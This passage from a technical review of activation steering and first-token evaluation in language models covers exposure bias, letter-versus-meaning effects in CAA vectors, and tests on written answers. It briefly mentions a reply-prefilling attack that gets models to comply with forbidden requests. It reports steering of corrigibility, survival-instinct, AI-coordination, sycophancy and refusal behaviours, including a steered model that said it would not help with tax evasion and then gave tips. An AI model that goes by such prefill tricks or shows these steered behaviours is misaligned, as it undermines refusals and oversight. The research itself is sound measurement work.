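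Early evidence suggests that the mismatch extends to a network's internal states. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) studied recurrent networks, which summarise everything so far in a state that they update at each step. For a network that generated vocal sounds, a two-dimensional map showed that hidden states from supplied and self-generated sequences were clearly separated by step 500. Training networks to make the two kinds of state indistinguishable brought them closer together. It also slightly improved character-by-character text prediction but made no difference to word-by-word prediction. Distances in such maps are only a rough guide, and the separation may be smaller in current models because a transformer can still look back at the original prompt.

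Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that exposure bias is a failure to generalise. A model that had learned the distribution of its training text perfectly would produce text just like it, so its training and generated text would not be mismatched. On this view, exposure bias should shrink as models improve. This is less reassuring about steering, which can push even a perfect model into contexts it would rarely produce by itself.

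He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, found that a model did only slightly worse when continuing its own text than when continuing real text. They gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia either a real passage or one it had written, and scored its next 20 tokens. Real passages improved scores by only about 1%, and the advantage didn't grow with passage length. Human raters' quality scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 on a five-point scale.

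Shuffling the words of the real passages did more damage, lowering one quality score by about 6% after 20 shuffled tokens and 9% after 60. But the damage faded as the model kept writing, which He and colleagues call self-recovery. They mainly measured text quality, though. A model can return to fluent prose without returning to its original opinion, and a sycophantic reply may be fluent throughout.

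Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, concluded the opposite. If a model makes an average error of ε per token on supplied text, they put its total error over T tokens of its own text between Tε, when errors don't build up, and T²ε in the worst case. For 500 tokens, the upper figure is 500 times the lower one. In GPT-2, the total grew almost as fast as the square of the length. It was 61% higher under greedy decoding, and 39% higher under ordinary sampling, than it would have been with no build-up.

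He et al. compared the quality of short continuations, while Arora et al. added up the disagreement between GPT-2 and a version of it fine-tuned on Wikipedia. They used the fine-tuned model to approximate the true distribution of text, but it may be unreliable on the repetitive passages that greedy decoding produces. The lower limit, Tε, is also an assumption, because a model could make fewer errors on its own text than on supplied text, as He et al. observed in a network trained without teacher forcing.

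Newer work on transformers doesn't settle the debate. Cen and colleagues improved language models by including some of the models' own tokens in training. This suggests that the mismatch still hurts performance, but Schmidt would explain such gains as better generalisation.

In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that human text became much less probable to GPT-2 when it followed the model's own text. They had GPT-2 continue human text for 32 tokens and then returned to the original text. Measured by average log-probability, GPT-2 gave its own tokens a typical probability of about 3% under full sampling and 30% under greedy decoding. But the first human token after them was about 6,000 times less probable than in the original text after full sampling, and about 15,000 times less probable after greedy decoding. After 32 random tokens,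 the drop was only about 600-fold. Fluent text leads the model to strongly expect particular continuations, and the human text was not written to match them.

In free-form generation, the model writes a continuation that fits what it has already written. If steering changes an early token, the rest of the answer can adapt to that change, so the effect may be larger than a test on supplied text suggests. But the model can also return to its usual answer as it writes, which would reduce the effect. Theory alone therefore can't predict whether the effect on a whole answer will be larger or smaller than the effect on a single token, or by how much. That depends on how often the particular model switches to a different answer and how often it returns to its usual one.

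## Unaltered models: the first token compared with the written answer

Researchers can test part of the single-token method without changing anything inside a model. They compare the answer indicated by the model's first-token scores with the answer it writes to the same question. If "C" scores highest among the letters but the model goes on to argue for option A, the margin between the letters' scores doesn't measure the choice a user would see.

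### Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma in 2024

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the first token with the written answer in six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral. They used 414 survey questions about public issues and MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply. For the written answer, the model replied under greedy decoding, and a classifier matched the text to an option or marked it as a refusal. For the survey classifier, they labelled 2,070 replies by hand and fine-tuned a Mistral model on 80% of them. It classified 99% of the remaining replies correctly, compared with 55% for string matching.

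On the survey questions, the first token and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a single letter, the rates were 51.4% and 13.2% for the same two models, and between 9.0% and 15.1% for the Mistral family. Comparing accuracy alone misses much of this disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 model scored only six points higher on its written answers (41.0%) than on its first tokens (34.9%), although more than half of its answers differed. Interpretability experiments usually compare the same prompt with and without an intervention, so disagreement on individual questions matters more for them than the gap in accuracy.

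Much of the disagreement came from refusals, which letter scores can hide. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the survey questions. But many mismatches remained even when refusals were excluded, because chat models often open with words like "Sure". Examples in the prompt also affected the letter scores. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token answer for the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

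Two months later, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested how stable each reading was. They added typos to MMLU questions, swapped words and reordered the options, then measured the entropy of the answers. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 2 if it divides its answers equally among four options. The table shows the results for reordered options.

| Model | Readings disagree | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
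|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

In Mistral, the first token and the written answer mostly agreed and were equally stable. In the other three models the written answers were more stable, and in Gemma they were also far more accurate (50.8% against 30.2%). Gemma usually began with "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space, so the answer letter came after the scored position, but scoring a later position helped only slightly.

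Stability can be misleading, though, because a model that refuses every version of a question is perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models follow instructions better, but the scored position can still be the wrong one. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on that passage. They asked the models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer correctly after seeing only the note. The models had to choose from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but the quoted question had its own instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote "A" and, on the next line, "50". It had answered the quoted question before making its forecast, but the method scored only the first position.

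Guo and colleagues measured the option mass, the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens. Its median was below one half in all nine models they tested with this prompt, and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in Qwen3-4B. Sometimes the cause was simply a missing space. Falcon's most probable next token was a space or a line break on every item, and Mistral's was on about half.

Because the usual method counts only the permitted answers, it returns a normal-looking forecast even when the option mass is almost zero. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUC of 0.493 for predicting whether the reader was right, no better than guessing. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.615.

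Written forecasts had a lower AUC than these repaired scores, by 0.077 on average across the three Qwen3 models and a Llama 3 model. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages. Token scores can distinguish a weak preference from a strong one even when the written answers are identical, which is one reason *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) gives for using them.

The margin can still be useful when the option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also studied a software tool that estimates a model's confidence from the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. On 500 trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ in each Qwen3 model, so the models were about to write something else. The probability of "True" alone predicted correctness slightly worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.473, but comparing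 it with the probability of "False" raised the AUC to 0.860.

A mismatch therefore shows that a readout is wrong for a particular model and prompt. It doesn't show that an internal mechanism fails to transfer, because these studies did not intervene on any mechanism. The computation behind the "True"–"False" margin might also determine the verdict in a written answer, even if the reply starts with another word. A match doesn't prove transfer either, so steering scored on answer letters still needs a separate test on written answers.

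Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, found similar weaknesses in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models that simulated human survey respondents. They presented the options with and without letters, and in original and reversed order, and measured agreement across these versions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token scores and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. It was 0.74 when the model had to fill in a short form with one of the permitted options, so restricting the answer was not itself the problem. Token-based methods were especially prone to invalid answers with reasoning models, even though they scored the first token after the reasoning.

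Label format also affects models that answer questions about images. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested 48 combinations of labels and punctuation. GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%, while the accuracy of an older model, LLaVA-OV, differed by almost 50 percentage points between two formats. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, merge "(A" into one token, so the plain "A" that the model has to output never appears as its own token in the prompt. Models with such tokenizers often did worse on the affected formats.

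### Forcing an unlikely opening

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, chose the first token themselves instead of testing whether it predicts the answer. For each maths problem, they ranked the possible first tokens by probability, skipping spaces and control markers. They forced the model to start with the token at a given rank, let it generate the rest as usual, and checked the final answer. The first tokens were mostly words like "First", "Let" or "To".

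The table gives their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for three recent models and one base model, which has had no chat training.

| Model | Probability of top opener | Correct after top opener | Correct after 20th opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B-it | 0.995 | 96.66% | 96.63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.773 | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Gemma4-31B base | lower than the chat version's | 70.01% | 55.30% |

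In Gemma4-31B-it, the twentieth opener had a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce it, so the only practical way to see how the model continues from it is to force it. The top opener was about three million times as probable, a margin of roughly 15 in natural-log units, but the model answered correctly almost equally often after either one.

The design separates two factors that ordinary sampling combines. If F is the first token,

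P(correct) = Σ_F P(F) × P(correct | F).

First-token scores give P(F), the probability that an answer starts with F, and forcing the model to start with F gives P(correct | F), its accuracy after that opening. Suppose an intervention moved half of the total probability from the top opener to the twentieth and changed nothing else. This would be a very large effect in a single-token experiment, but accuracy would fall by only about 0.015 percentage points in Gemma4-31B-it, 3.1 points in Qwen3.6-27B and 7.4 points in the Gemma base model.

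The forced word did affect the rest of the text. Kim and No removed it, compared the meanings of what followed, and found that different openers led the models to the same answer through different kinds of solution. The averages don't show whether the models solved the same problems with each opener.

Recovery is relatively easy in maths, because a problem has one correct answer and a model can reach it from many starting points. Opening with "Let" commits the model to very little, whereas answering "Yes" to the Great Wall question commits it to a position. The near-equality in Gemma4-31B-it is good evidence that an opener's probability can poorly predict the quality of what follows, but it doesn't mean that every opener is harmless.

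### Bare letters, supplied openings and full options

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to reply with only a letter. Another is to write the start of its reply, for example "The correct option is:", so that a letter is likely to come next. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) compared both on eight models in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. The table shows MMLU results for four of them. The first two columns show how often the most probable token in the full vocabulary was a valid letter. The last three show accuracy when all tokens except the letters are ignored.

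| Model | Valid letter: plain prompt | Valid letter: supplied opening | Accuracy: plain prompt | Accuracy: letter requested | Accuracy: supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

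With a plain prompt, Llama-3.1-8B would seldom have started its answer with a letter, but the option letter it scored highest was still correct 63.1% of the time. Asking for a letter had mixed effects on accuracy. In the 2024 studies, models also didn't always comply with this request, and the smallest Llama 2 model's first-token and written answers disagreed on half of the MMLU questions despite it.

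A model that obeys the request has to answer without writing any reasoning first. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects accuracy across 36 models. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 43.1% when the models had to give only a final answer and 73.6% when they could reason first. The difference on MMLU was much smaller, 59.4% against 62.0%.

Supplying the start of the reply usually puts the answer at the scored position. It also reduces a problem that Cappelletti and colleagues identified, in which the first token matches an option letter but isn't the model's answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". In some tests, letter scores after a supplied opening were more accurate than open-ended answers. Accuracy doesn't show whether the two methods chose the same options, but a difference in accuracy means that they chose differently on some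 questions.

The new constraint is that the researcher has written part of the reply. This makes the context off-policy if the model would have started differently. It also discourages refusals, so on sensitive questions it can remove the behaviour the researcher wants to study. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted the technique from an attack that gets models to comply with forbidden requests by starting their replies with agreement.

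Supplying the opening words of the model's reply can also fail. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a probability below 1 in 10,000 of giving a valid bare number after a supplied opening. Ahnert and colleagues found that starting the reply with "My answer is" improved predictions of how people voted much less than making the model fill in a form did.

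Scoring the full text of each option avoids letters. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the researcher adds one option at a time to the question, so the order of the options cannot matter. But this is teacher forcing, so the score depends on each option's length and exact wording, and the model cannot compare the options because it never sees them together. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a study of healthcare exam questions, reports lower accuracy with this method than with prompted answers and attributes the gap partly to the model's inability to work by elimination. In the 36-model comparison by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, scoring full answers gave 39.9% on MMLU, about 22 points below written answers with reasoning.

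Written answers also need to be scored reliably. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's measured multiple-choice accuracy was 23.8 points lower when they extracted answers by pattern matching than when they used a judge model. Across a larger sample of models and tasks, the judge's labels agreed with human ones 97.5% of the time. Because an intervention can itself cause refusals, researchers also need to check the option mass and read some full replies while the intervention is active.

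## Steering with the answer labels reassigned

A steering vector that raises the score of "C" may strengthen the meaning that C stands for, or it may just make the model more likely to choose that letter, whatever it stands for. Researchers can't distinguish these effects with a forced-choice test that always uses the same labels, but they can if they keep the vector fixed and change which letter stands for which meaning.

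### How CAA builds a vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their vectors from questions with two lettered options. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. To get a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to let people modify the model, they made two copies of each question. One copy ended with the letter of the corrigible answer and the other with the opposite letter. They ran both through the model and recorded the residual stream at the letter. The vector is the average difference:

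v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − h(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)].

Here h(p, c) is the residual stream at a chosen layer after question p and letter c, c⁺ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and c⁻ is the other letter. The number of questions, N, ranged from 290 to 1,000 depending on the behaviour. Steering added αv at every position after the user's prompt, with a positive α to increase the behaviour and a negative α to reduce it.

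The two copies differ only in the last letter, so the subtraction removes the topic and wording of the question. It leaves both the effect of answering one way instead of the other and the difference between the tokens "A" and "B". Panickssery (2023) found in *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets* that Llama 2 7B's activations for the two letters separated from the first layer, while those for sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers separated only around layers 10 to 15.

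The usual remedy is to vary which letter stands for the behaviour. Suppose m is the activation difference due to the behaviour, l is the difference between "A" and "B", and a share p of the questions use A for the behaviour. If the two differences simply add up, then

v = m + (2p − 1)l.

With p = 0.5 the letter part cancels, and with p = 1 all of it remains.

A steering vector can work better with one answer letter than the other even when the letters are balanced. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised the letters in 40 datasets and measured how steeply the margin rose with α. The slope still depended on which letter stood for the target behaviour. One corrigibility vector worked better when that letter was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A.

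### Moving the labels under a frozen vector

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies the unbalanced case, where each meaning keeps the same letter while the vector is built. Its main dataset is *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 155,000 social norms in which the same behaviour can be expected or taboo depending on the circumstances. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer.

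Each prompt describes a scenario, lists A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and ends with "Answer:". To build a taboo-to-expected vector, Gao and colleagues paired scenarios that shared a setting and behaviour but had different labels. They averaged the difference in the residual stream at the end of the prompt, before any answer letter. Both prompts in a pair end with the same token, so the letters can't enter the vector as they do in the original CAA. But a model that judges both scenarios correctly is about to answer "C" in one and "A" in the other, and the vector can also pick up that difference.

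They then fixed the vector, the layer (about three quarters of the way through the network), the position (the end of the prompt) and the strength (α = 0.8). They did this for three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was tested on 512 pairs, and no combination of setting and behaviour appeared in both the training and test data.

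Suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the taboo-to-expected vector acts on the meanings, it should raise A relative to B. If it acts on the old letters, it should raise C relative to A, even though C now means normal. The table shows both cases for a made-up vector that raises its target's log-probability by 2, lowers its source's by 1 and leaves the third option's unchanged.

| What the vector follows | A | B | C | Meaning effect (A over B) | Old-letter effect (C over A) |
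|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | +2 | −1 | 0 | +3 | −2 |
| Old letters | −1 | 0 | +2 | −1 | +3 |

Gao and colleagues measured both effects under all six ways of assigning the labels. The next table gives the average changes in the margin across the four models and three vectors.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Old-letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
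| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A change of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target letter against the source letter by about 100, so the original test would look very successful. After the rotation in the second row, the vector still strongly favoured the old letter but moved the model slightly away from the intended meaning. The mildest change swapped normal and expected and left taboo at A. The meaning effect there was still 2.18, about half the old-letter effect.

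These figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the original gain came from the letters and how much from the meanings. Suppose the vector adds one fixed amount for an option's letter and another for its meaning. Each meaning is paired with each letter equally often across the six assignments, so averaging over them separates the two effects. The averages are about 3.6 for the old letters and 1.0 for the meanings. They add up to 4.6, almost exactly the gain under the original labels, as they should if the assumption holds. By this estimate, letters account for a little over three quarters of the gain and meaning for the rest.

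For each CAA vector, Gao and colleagues made five random vectors of the same length and subtracted their average effect from the CAA vector's. The table shows these differences. The subtraction rules out the possibility that any vector of that length would shift the letters in the same way. The control is fairly weak, though, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions usually has little effect on the scores of three particular tokens.

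### Letters, other symbols and rows

In the first experiment C was always the third row of the list, so a vector that favours C might instead favour the last option. To distinguish these two possibilities, Gao and colleagues combined the six assignments of meanings with three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six orders of the rows, for 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 conditions. They treated C, Z and 3 as counterparts because each is the third symbol in its set.

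For example, X could mean expected, Y taboo and Z normal, with the options listed in the order Z, X, Y. If the effect of the taboo-to-expected vector depends on meaning, the vector raises X relative to Y. If the effect depends on the old letters, the vector raises Z relative to X, because Z and X correspond to C and A. If it depends on row position, the vector raises Y relative to Z, because Y is now in the third row and Z in the first.

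| Model | Meaning effect | Old-letter effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The letter or its counterpart mattered more than the row in every model, and more than the meaning in every model except Qwen. Much of the effect depended on the actual letters, since replacing A, B and C with digits reduced it by 84% in Qwen, 88% in Gemma and 93% in Mistral.

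Gao and colleagues checked whether the models could keep track of the new labels by asking them directly which symbol stood for which meaning, and the table includes only the combinations of model, meanings and symbols that passed. Before steering, the models still classified only 47–51% of the scenarios correctly on average, where guessing would give 33%. They could have lost track of the labels while classifying, but part of the difficulty may lie in the data, because Ziems and colleagues report that outside raters judged only about half of a sample of NormBank's annotations fully correct. When Gao and colleagues kept only the 309 pairs that the unsteered model classified correctly under all six A/B/C assignments, the old-letter effect was still larger, at 1.46 against 1.03.

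### Depth and the output-sensitive component

The balance between letter and meaning depends heavily on the layer. Gao and colleagues built vectors at four depths, gave them the same length, and repeated the five reassignments. They measured each effect as the target letter's probability minus the source letter's, counting only the three options. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The meaning effects are calculated from the old-letter effects and the differences that Gao and colleagues report.

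| Depth in the network | Original labels | Old-letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.8 | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| 62.5% | 24.1 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 30.5 | 21.5 | −2.1 |
| 87.5% | 17.1 | 16.0 | −4.8 |

The vectors at 50% and 62.5% depth produce nearly identical gains under the original labels, but the first mostly follows meaning and the second mostly follows letters. The usual forced-choice score would not show this difference. The difference between depths also limits what the main experiment implies about other CAA studies, because Panickssery and colleagues found that steering worked best around layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, much earlier than the three-quarters point.

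Research on unaltered models suggests why depth matters. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B as they answered multiple-choice questions, then reassigned the letters without retraining the probes. The probes could identify the winning option, but not its letter, in the middle layers just after the last option. They could identify the letter in late layers at the end of the prompt. A vector taken from a late layer at the end of the prompt would therefore probably contain the letter. Both models are small, and neither is among the four that Gao and colleagues steered.

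Gao and colleagues also took the activation difference earlier, at the end of the scenario, before the question and options. This reduced the old-letter effect from 21.8 to 0.4 points, but it also reduced the meaning effect from 1.7 to 0.7 points, so the earlier position gave a vector with little effect of either kind rather than a cleaner one.

They next looked for the part of the original vector that was responsible for the letter effect. For many training prompts, they computed the gradient of each margin between two letters with respect to the residual stream h at the end of the prompt:

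g = ∇ₕ [z(A) − z(B)],

and likewise for the other pairs. This gradient is the direction in which a small push changes the margin fastest. The gradients from different prompts were similar enough that 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model, captured over 90% of their squared length on validation prompts. If the columns of U are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length one, the vector splits into two parts:

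v = UUᵀv + (v − UUᵀv).

The first part, the output-sensitive component, contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length (about 39% of its length) and by itself kept 96.3% of the old-letter effect. The remainder, with 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0% of the effect. Scaling the remainder up to the length of the whole vector made almost no difference.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design. The component consists of the directions that move the letter scores, and the experiment measures only those scores. The remainder of the vector would therefore have had little effect as long as the linear approximation held, whether the vector followed letters or meaning. The remainder could still affect other words in a written answer.

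A more informative comparison uses random vectors confined to the same few directions and matched to the component in length. These disturbed the letter probabilities almost as much overall but produced an old-letter effect of only 0.9 points, against 20.7 for the component. So the CAA vector acts specifically on the letters that stood for the target and source when Gao and colleagues built it, rather than just disturbing the letter probabilities in general.

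### When the meaning prevails

The result on NormBank isn't specific to CAA. Gao and colleagues got the same ordering in three models with a method that steers selected attention heads instead of the residual stream. But the ordering did not hold on every dataset or in every model.

On Social Chemistry 101, where the model labels everyday actions as bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was positive and larger than the old-letter effect under all five reassignments. The two were closest at 11.2 and 2.5 percentage points. The difference from NormBank could come from the task, but Gao and colleagues also steered more strongly, did not match the actions in each pair, and steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma near the middle of the network. On NormBank, the meaning effect was also larger at that depth, so the layer may explain much of the difference. The layer can't explain Qwen's results, because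 they steered Qwen at the same layer in both experiments.

MNLI is a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the same layers and strength as for NormBank, the average old-letter effect was larger than the average meaning effect under all five reassignments. Qwen's meaning effect was larger every time, by 1.97 on average, while in the other three models the old-letter effect was larger, by 1.27 to 3.09. Understanding the task does not seem to be enough to make a model follow meaning. Qwen was often the most accurate of the four before steering, but Gemma was also well above chance, at 64–67%, and had the largest old-letter advantage.

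Even on NormBank, the original vector carried some meaning. When the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the vector favoured the target word in all four models and for all three contrasts. It did the same with made-up words defined in the prompt, such as "wug". The weaker influence of meaning can therefore show up in the score when there are no answer letters for the vector to favour.

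Gao and colleagues also built a vector that averages over all six assignments of the letters, which is the three-option version of setting p = 0.5. When scaled to the same length as the original vector, it produced a gain of only 1.26 under the original labels, compared with 4.62 for the original. But with whole words as answers, its gain was larger, at 3.91 compared with 2.85. Across the 108 conditions, its effect followed meaning more than letters in every model except Mistral, where it followed letters slightly more. A researcher who chose between the two vectors by their gain on the original questions would have picked the one that worked less well with whole-word answers.

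Steering can inflate forced-choice scores without favouring particular letters. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found that steering against stereotypes in Qwen models often worked by moving answers to "unknown", although in a Llama model it changed the preference itself. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, found that a fixed vector meant to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even if wrong. Reassigning the labels might not expose either problem, because the steered model can keep choosing "unknown" or its existing favourite whichever letter that answer is given.

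When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B in the test questions, the published CAA vectors for hallucination and refusal produced gains 94–110% as large as the original ones. This is good evidence that the gains came from the meaning of the answers, but the models were still choosing between two letters that the researcher supplied. When the same Llama 2 models wrote their own answers, the refusal vector did not make them refuse more often.

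## Steering tested on open-ended answers

The refusal result comes from one of several studies that measured steering on multiple-choice questions and on answers the models wrote themselves. In an early example, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) used a CAA vector to make a model more corrigible and asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the prompt listed (A) for yes and (B) for no, the model chose A. Without the options, the steered model wrote that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

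Pres and colleagues proposed that a test of steering should meet four criteria: use open-ended contexts, consider how confident the model was in its tokens, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include an unsteered baseline. They illustrated the second criterion with a vector meant to make the model favour immediate rewards. The prompt asked whether the model wanted a car now or a better one in a year, and started its reply with a farsighted preference. Steering seemed to have failed because the model continued with "latter", the patient choice. But "immediate" was just as probable, at 0.39, so another random draw could easily have given the opposite answer. Without steering, no impatient word was among the ten most probable tokens.

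Pres and colleagues' own test met the first criterion only partly. It used 50 open-ended prompts per dataset, but GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and the researchers measured the probability that Llama 2 7B Chat assigned to them. The corrigibility vector had small, erratic effects, and the vector for immediate rewards made both impatient and patient continuations less probable. Because Llama was scored on text it had not written (teacher forcing), the results are weak evidence about what it would write.

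### A favourable result with rebuilt vectors

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, had a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model write its own answers to held-out multiple-choice questions with the options removed. They steered the model in each direction and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The table gives their CAA results. One-boxing is a preference for taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory.

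| Behaviour | Probability of target letter: negative steering | Probability of target letter: positive steering | Written score: positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 13.9% | 68.9% | 0.22 |
| Corrigibility | 24.3% | 85.7% | 2.28 |
| One-boxing | 31.9% | 65.1% | 2.66 |
| Refusal | 23.3% | 87.5% | 0.40 |
| Self-awareness | 14.4% | 64.9% | 0.76 |
| Survival instinct | 22.1% | 61.7% | 0.89 |
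| Wealth-seeking | 28.2% | 63.8% | 0.44 |

Steering moved written answers in the intended direction for all seven behaviours, but the size of its effect on forced-choice answers poorly predicted the size of its effect on written ones. Letter probability changed most for refusal, which had the second-smallest change in written score, and least for one-boxing, which had the largest change in written score. The rank correlation between the two effects is about −0.46, which is compatible with no relationship because there are only seven behaviours.

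For the written answers, Im and Li built new vectors rather than reusing the multiple-choice ones. They added a written response to each question and took the activations at its last token. They tuned the steering strength for the multiple-choice test but used fixed multipliers of 1 and −1 for the written one. The result shows that the same method can work in both formats, but not that a vector built from answer letters still works on written answers. Because the negative-steering score is subtracted from the positive-steering score, the result also does not show whether positive steering increased the behaviour compared with no steering.

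### A frozen intervention in four models

Raj tested frozen vectors on written answers from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and included the unsteered models. To limit side effects, Raj required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to be at least −3 percentage points on each of three benchmarks.

Each model then answered 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour under negative steering, no steering and positive steering, using greedy decoding. With three behaviours, this gave 288 triplets of answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not know the model or the condition, scored each answer from 0 to 4. If s₋, s₀ and s₊ are the average scores under the three conditions, two quantities help separate the intended effect from side effects:

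directional effect = (s₊ − s₋) / 2

shared effect = (s₊ + s₋) / 2 − s₀

The directional effect is what steering is supposed to produce. The shared effect is a change that occurs whichever way the researcher steers. The split is rough because steering could be stronger in one direction than in the other.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering | Directional effect | Shared effect |
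|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | +0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | +0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 | about 0 | about +0.22 |

The effect of sycophancy steering transferred to open-ended answers in both directions, with a larger shift on prompts about language-processing research than on political ones. Negative steering made the models refuse less, but positive steering did not make them refuse more. Steering with the hallucination vector raised the hallucination score about equally in both directions, so it gave no control over the behaviour.

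In one of Raj's refusal examples, Llama 3.1 under negative steering was asked how to avoid paying taxes. It first wrote that it couldn't provide information on that, then gave several tips for reducing a tax bill. A score based on the opening words would have counted this as a refusal and missed the tips. Raj picked the example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

Unfamiliar questions are unlikely to explain the hallucination result, because the same frozen vectors worked on new questions when the model chose between two answers. Raj tested them on 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The score moved as intended in seven of eight combinations of model and direction, and all seven confidence intervals excluded zero.

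General damage to the models may have contributed. Across the study's seven behaviours, the steering settings chosen under the same limit lowered accuracy on written solutions to GSM8K problems by an average of 10.2 percentage points, though only 14 of the 56 declines were statistically clear. If steering in either direction makes a model more error-prone, a judge will find more false statements in both conditions. The three benchmarks used to limit steering strength could miss this damage because none required a long written answer.

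### Answers that never ended

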